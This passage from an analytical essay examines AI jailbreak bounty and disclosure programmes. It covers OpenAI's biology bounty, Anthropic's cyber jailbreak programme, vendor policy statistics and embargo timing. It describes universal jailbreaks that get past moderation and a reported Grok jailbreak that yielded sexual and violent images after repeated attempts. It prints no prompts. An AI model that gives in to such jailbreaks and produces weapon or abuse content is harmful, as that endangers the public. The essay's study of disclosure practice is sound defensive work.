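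OpenAI tests for universality in much the same way. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got answers to five biology questions in a fresh chat without setting off the company's moderation.

Paying only for universal jailbreaks keeps trivial reports out, but universality is an imperfect measure of danger. An accurate answer about the hardest step in making a weapon could help an attacker more than shallow answers to all five questions. OpenAI can pay a smaller award for a partial success, but researchers can't know beforehand whether it will, so they can't count on that money when deciding whether to spend a month on the problem.

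### The cyber jailbreak programme

Anthropic announced its newest programme on 30 June 2026, as the US government lifted the export controls on Fable 5. It also runs through HackerOne, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and send it to other affected companies. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports.

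The programme covers ways of getting Fable 5 to give hacking help that its safeguards should block. Anthropic doesn't count tricks that reveal Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, because it publishes those itself. Staff grade each finding on the company's draft severity scale. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak already in use against a power grid, Anthropic says it will start deploying temporary defences as soon as it confirms the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

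Anthropic's announcements give no figures for submissions, rejected reports or the time taken to fix a jailbreak. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the open terms have brought in findings that people would otherwise have posted online or kept to themselves.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains why Anthropic treats hacking more openly than biological weapons. The timing supports their explanation, but the subjects also differ in ways that could justify different rules. Defenders can use a report about hacking to repair their own systems, while hardly anybody can protect themselves by reading how to get a model to describe a pathogen. Anthropic also lets researchers publish ordinary software flaws they report through its bounty. It says in its policy, "We fully support researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities," and asks only to coordinate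 the timing.

The danger of a jailbreak is a better reason to keep the prompt secret than to keep everything about it secret. Participants in the weapons bounty may not disclose "even resolved" jailbreaks without consent. A jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on another company's model, which is a reason to keep the method from the public but also to tell the other company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements leave unclear whether participants may tell other companies.

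The cyber programme does little to reassure a researcher worried about another shutdown. Anthropic has promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and its announcements set no limits on what the officials may do next.

### How common these policies are

Most AI companies are much smaller than these six. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports a survey of 264 AI vendors, more than a third of which had no reporting channel. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and 8% offered little more than a contact address. Among developers of foundation models, only 8% had no channel.

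A disclosure policy often doesn't help a jailbreaker. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and the researchers counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
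| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Although the numbers are small, vendors clearly welcome reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own trade secrets much more than reports that a model gives harmful answers. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 reported AI incidents and found that most concerned content safety, which the policies cover least.

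The vendors' most common reasons for excluding a flaw were that it had no demonstrable security impact or that the model was behaving as expected. Some said they could not reproduce such flaws reliably. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". The session argument makes sense for account security, where the victim is another user, but not for a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon, because the victims may never have used the product.

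Vendors whose policies mention AI flaws also offer better terms. Two thirds of these policies contain some kind of safe harbor, compared with 18% of policies that don't mention AI, and more of them give a timetable for replying. Piao and colleagues don't show that mentioning AI causes these differences, and companies with large security teams probably both cover AI and offer better terms.

### What bounties bring in, and what they hide

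Bounties let researchers do work that the ordinary terms of service forbid, and they get the findings to people who can act on them. Piao and colleagues cite earlier studies of ordinary software in which bounties brought in more reports, often for less than the company would have spent on internal security. The payment also gives researchers an alternative to selling what they find. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might offer a jailbreak on the black market.

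It is harder to establish whether bounties get jailbreaks fixed sooner, because the companies' announcements don't include repair times or compare bounty reports with jailbreaks posted online. The February 2025 challenge did expose weaknesses in a demonstration system, and finding them then was better than finding them after release.

OpenAI's agreement for the biology bounty requires researchers to keep secret every prompt, answer and finding, and all communication with the company. Some potential testers may refuse such terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a forum user who was interested in the subject but thought that signing was "a lot to ask". They also cite Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty and asks why anybody would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it. A few complaints don't show how many capable people stayed away, and the companies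 haven't said how many applicants dropped out when they saw the agreement.

OpenAI gives itself more freedom to disclose flaws than it gives the people who test its models. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its staff or AI agents find in other companies' software. OpenAI normally reports these privately first, but the policy also sets out when and how it will go public. The rules needn't be identical, because ordinary software flaws are safer to publish than prompts for biological weapons. Still, OpenAI could let its testers say that they had found a universal jailbreak, when they reported it, and whether it still worked, without revealing any of the prompt.

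Secrecy also lets a company choose which results the public hears about. Anthropic announced at Fable 5's launch that its bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreak. A tester bound by a confidentiality agreement couldn't have announced the opposite result. Anthropic and HackerOne did publicise the successful attacks of February 2025, but readers can't tell how many other rounds took place, or how they ended, unless Anthropic tells them.

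Few bounties cover bias or misinformation, although Piao and colleagues found that some vendors had introduced payments for bias by 2024. OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Some limit like this is sensible, because people could otherwise submit thousands of insulting replies. But it also means that a researcher who shows that a model gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group may have nobody to report it to.

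That researcher is at least free to publish, since no bounty agreement covers the finding and publishing it gives attackers almost nothing. But because the finding is out of scope, the researcher loses money, legal protection and a company's duty to reply. For research on bias, a bounty that permanently barred disclosure could be worse than no bounty.

### Why software deadlines fit jailbreaks badly

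In ordinary software security, a publication deadline gives the vendor a reason to fix a flaw quickly, because its customers will learn of the flaw whether or not a patch is ready. Once the patch is out, the published details help attackers only against people who haven't installed it.

Companies can rarely patch a jailbreak completely. Even Anthropic's retrained classifier doesn't stop every attempt at Amazon's technique, and attackers can try new wording. A published prompt can stay useful to them as a starting point long after the company has responded. Publishing it on day 90 does more lasting harm than publishing the details of a repaired software flaw.

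Researchers and companies can find it hard to agree even on whether a jailbreak still works. In July 2026, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) described a method found by researchers at the security company Mindgard. A video showed it working that weekend, but Grok refused every time Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually produce the forbidden images. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios. If permission to publish had depended on a fix, SpaceXAI could have cited the refusals as evidence that the jailbreak was fixed, while Mindgard could have cited the video as evidence that it still worked.

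AI companies can also move on to a new model before the usual 90-day disclosure embargo ends. OpenAI opened its GPT-5.5 bounty on 23 April 2026 and ended testing of that model 95 days later, on 27 July. An embargo on a jailbreak reported midway through that period would have expired after OpenAI had moved its testers to GPT-5.6. The public would have learned about a weakness in the old model without knowing whether the new one shared it.

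A hard deadline could also encourage the overreaction that researchers fear. With a week left before publication, a company without a precise fix may lower its classifier's cutoff and block thousands of harmless requests. A rushed software vendor may also ship a bad patch, but it usually can't get rid of the problem by refusing to serve a whole category of customers.

Without deadlines, a company would face no outside pressure and might not respond to reports, as happened with Barton-Cooper's email. He and Gleave propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, whichever comes first. Researchers could tell governments and other affected developers about a jailbreak at any time. The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would also manage the embargo and publish figures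 on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were, and how long they took to fix.

A general description puts less pressure on a company than a working prompt, because the company can dispute it and outsiders can't check it. The clearinghouse would help by confirming that the jailbreak worked on a particular date. General descriptions also seem safe enough for companies to use themselves, since HackerOne published the main types of attack from the February 2025 challenge.

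Anthropic's cyber programme comes closest to this arrangement because it already lets finders publish and warn other companies. But its published descriptions don't say how long Anthropic can keep asking a finder for more time. If finders could publish a summary after a fixed period, but had to withhold the prompt while it still worked on any major model, they would have some leverage without giving attackers the method.
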